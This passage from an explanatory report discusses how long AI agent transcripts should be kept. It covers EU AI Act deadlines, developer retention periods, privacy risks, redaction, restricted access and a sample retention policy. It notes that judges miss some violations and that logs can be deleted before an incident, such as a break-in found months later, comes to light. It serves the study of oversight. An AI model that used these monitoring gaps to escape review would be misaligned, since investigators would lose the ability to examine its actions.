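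These rules do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the separate duty to report serious incidents kept its original date of 2 August 2026. A provider could therefore have to report an incident before the law requires it to keep the logs needed to explain what happened.

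Developers' retention periods can be much shorter. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it. The business that runs the agent can still keep its own copy, but that copy may lack records that only the developer has, such as the full reasoning.

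Keeping only detected violations for longer has the same drawback as auditing only flagged transcripts, because both leave out the violations that the judge missed. If a customer complained about one of those violations after six weeks, its record would probably be gone.

Even six months would have been too short for the fourth break-in. It took place in January 2026 and Anthropic found it in August.

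### The privacy case against keeping everything

Privacy is a serious reason not to keep every transcript for years, even when storage is cheap. A mailbox agent's transcripts often contain messages from people who never used the agent and may not know it exists. A single breach could expose all of these messages, and the damage grows with each year of stored data. European privacy law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and possible future usefulness is a weak purpose. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add that keeping records to hold people accountable can itself raise surveillance concerns, for example when an agent works in an employee's name.

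Nagarajan and colleagues point out that their summaries contain names, addresses and other personal data, so the summaries need the same protection as the transcripts. An operator who keeps only summaries loses evidence but still has much of the privacy risk.

Redaction helps more, as long as it preserves the relationships a reviewer needs. If a program replaces every email address with the same black bar, reviewers can't check whether the agent wrote to someone the user had not mentioned. They can if each address is replaced with its own code throughout the transcript. Some content is harder to disguise, such as a medical history that identifies a patient without naming them. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports while the developer keeps the complete version for investigators.

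Restricting access to a transcript protects the people and organisations in it while keeping the full version intact. Anthropic planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one break-in and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. It gave METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience a different view of the same record. A developer may need the whole transcript, while someone whose booking an agent cancelled may need only that action, the authority behind it and a way to have it corrected. However, restricted access does not protect people from the company that holds the data, or from a court order or a breach.

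Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer periods where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, for example when agents can make purchases or help with financial decisions. Extending the period after an incident affects far fewer people than keeping everything, but it can preserve only the records that still exist when somebody notices the problem.

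The default period should therefore reflect how long it usually takes to discover problems. The operator in the illustration could keep all 100,000 transcripts for a year under restricted access, and then keep only the flagged runs, a random 2% of the others and any under a hold. This would delete about 94% of the transcripts after a year. If somebody later reported an incident in an unflagged run, its transcript would have only a 2% chance of still existing.
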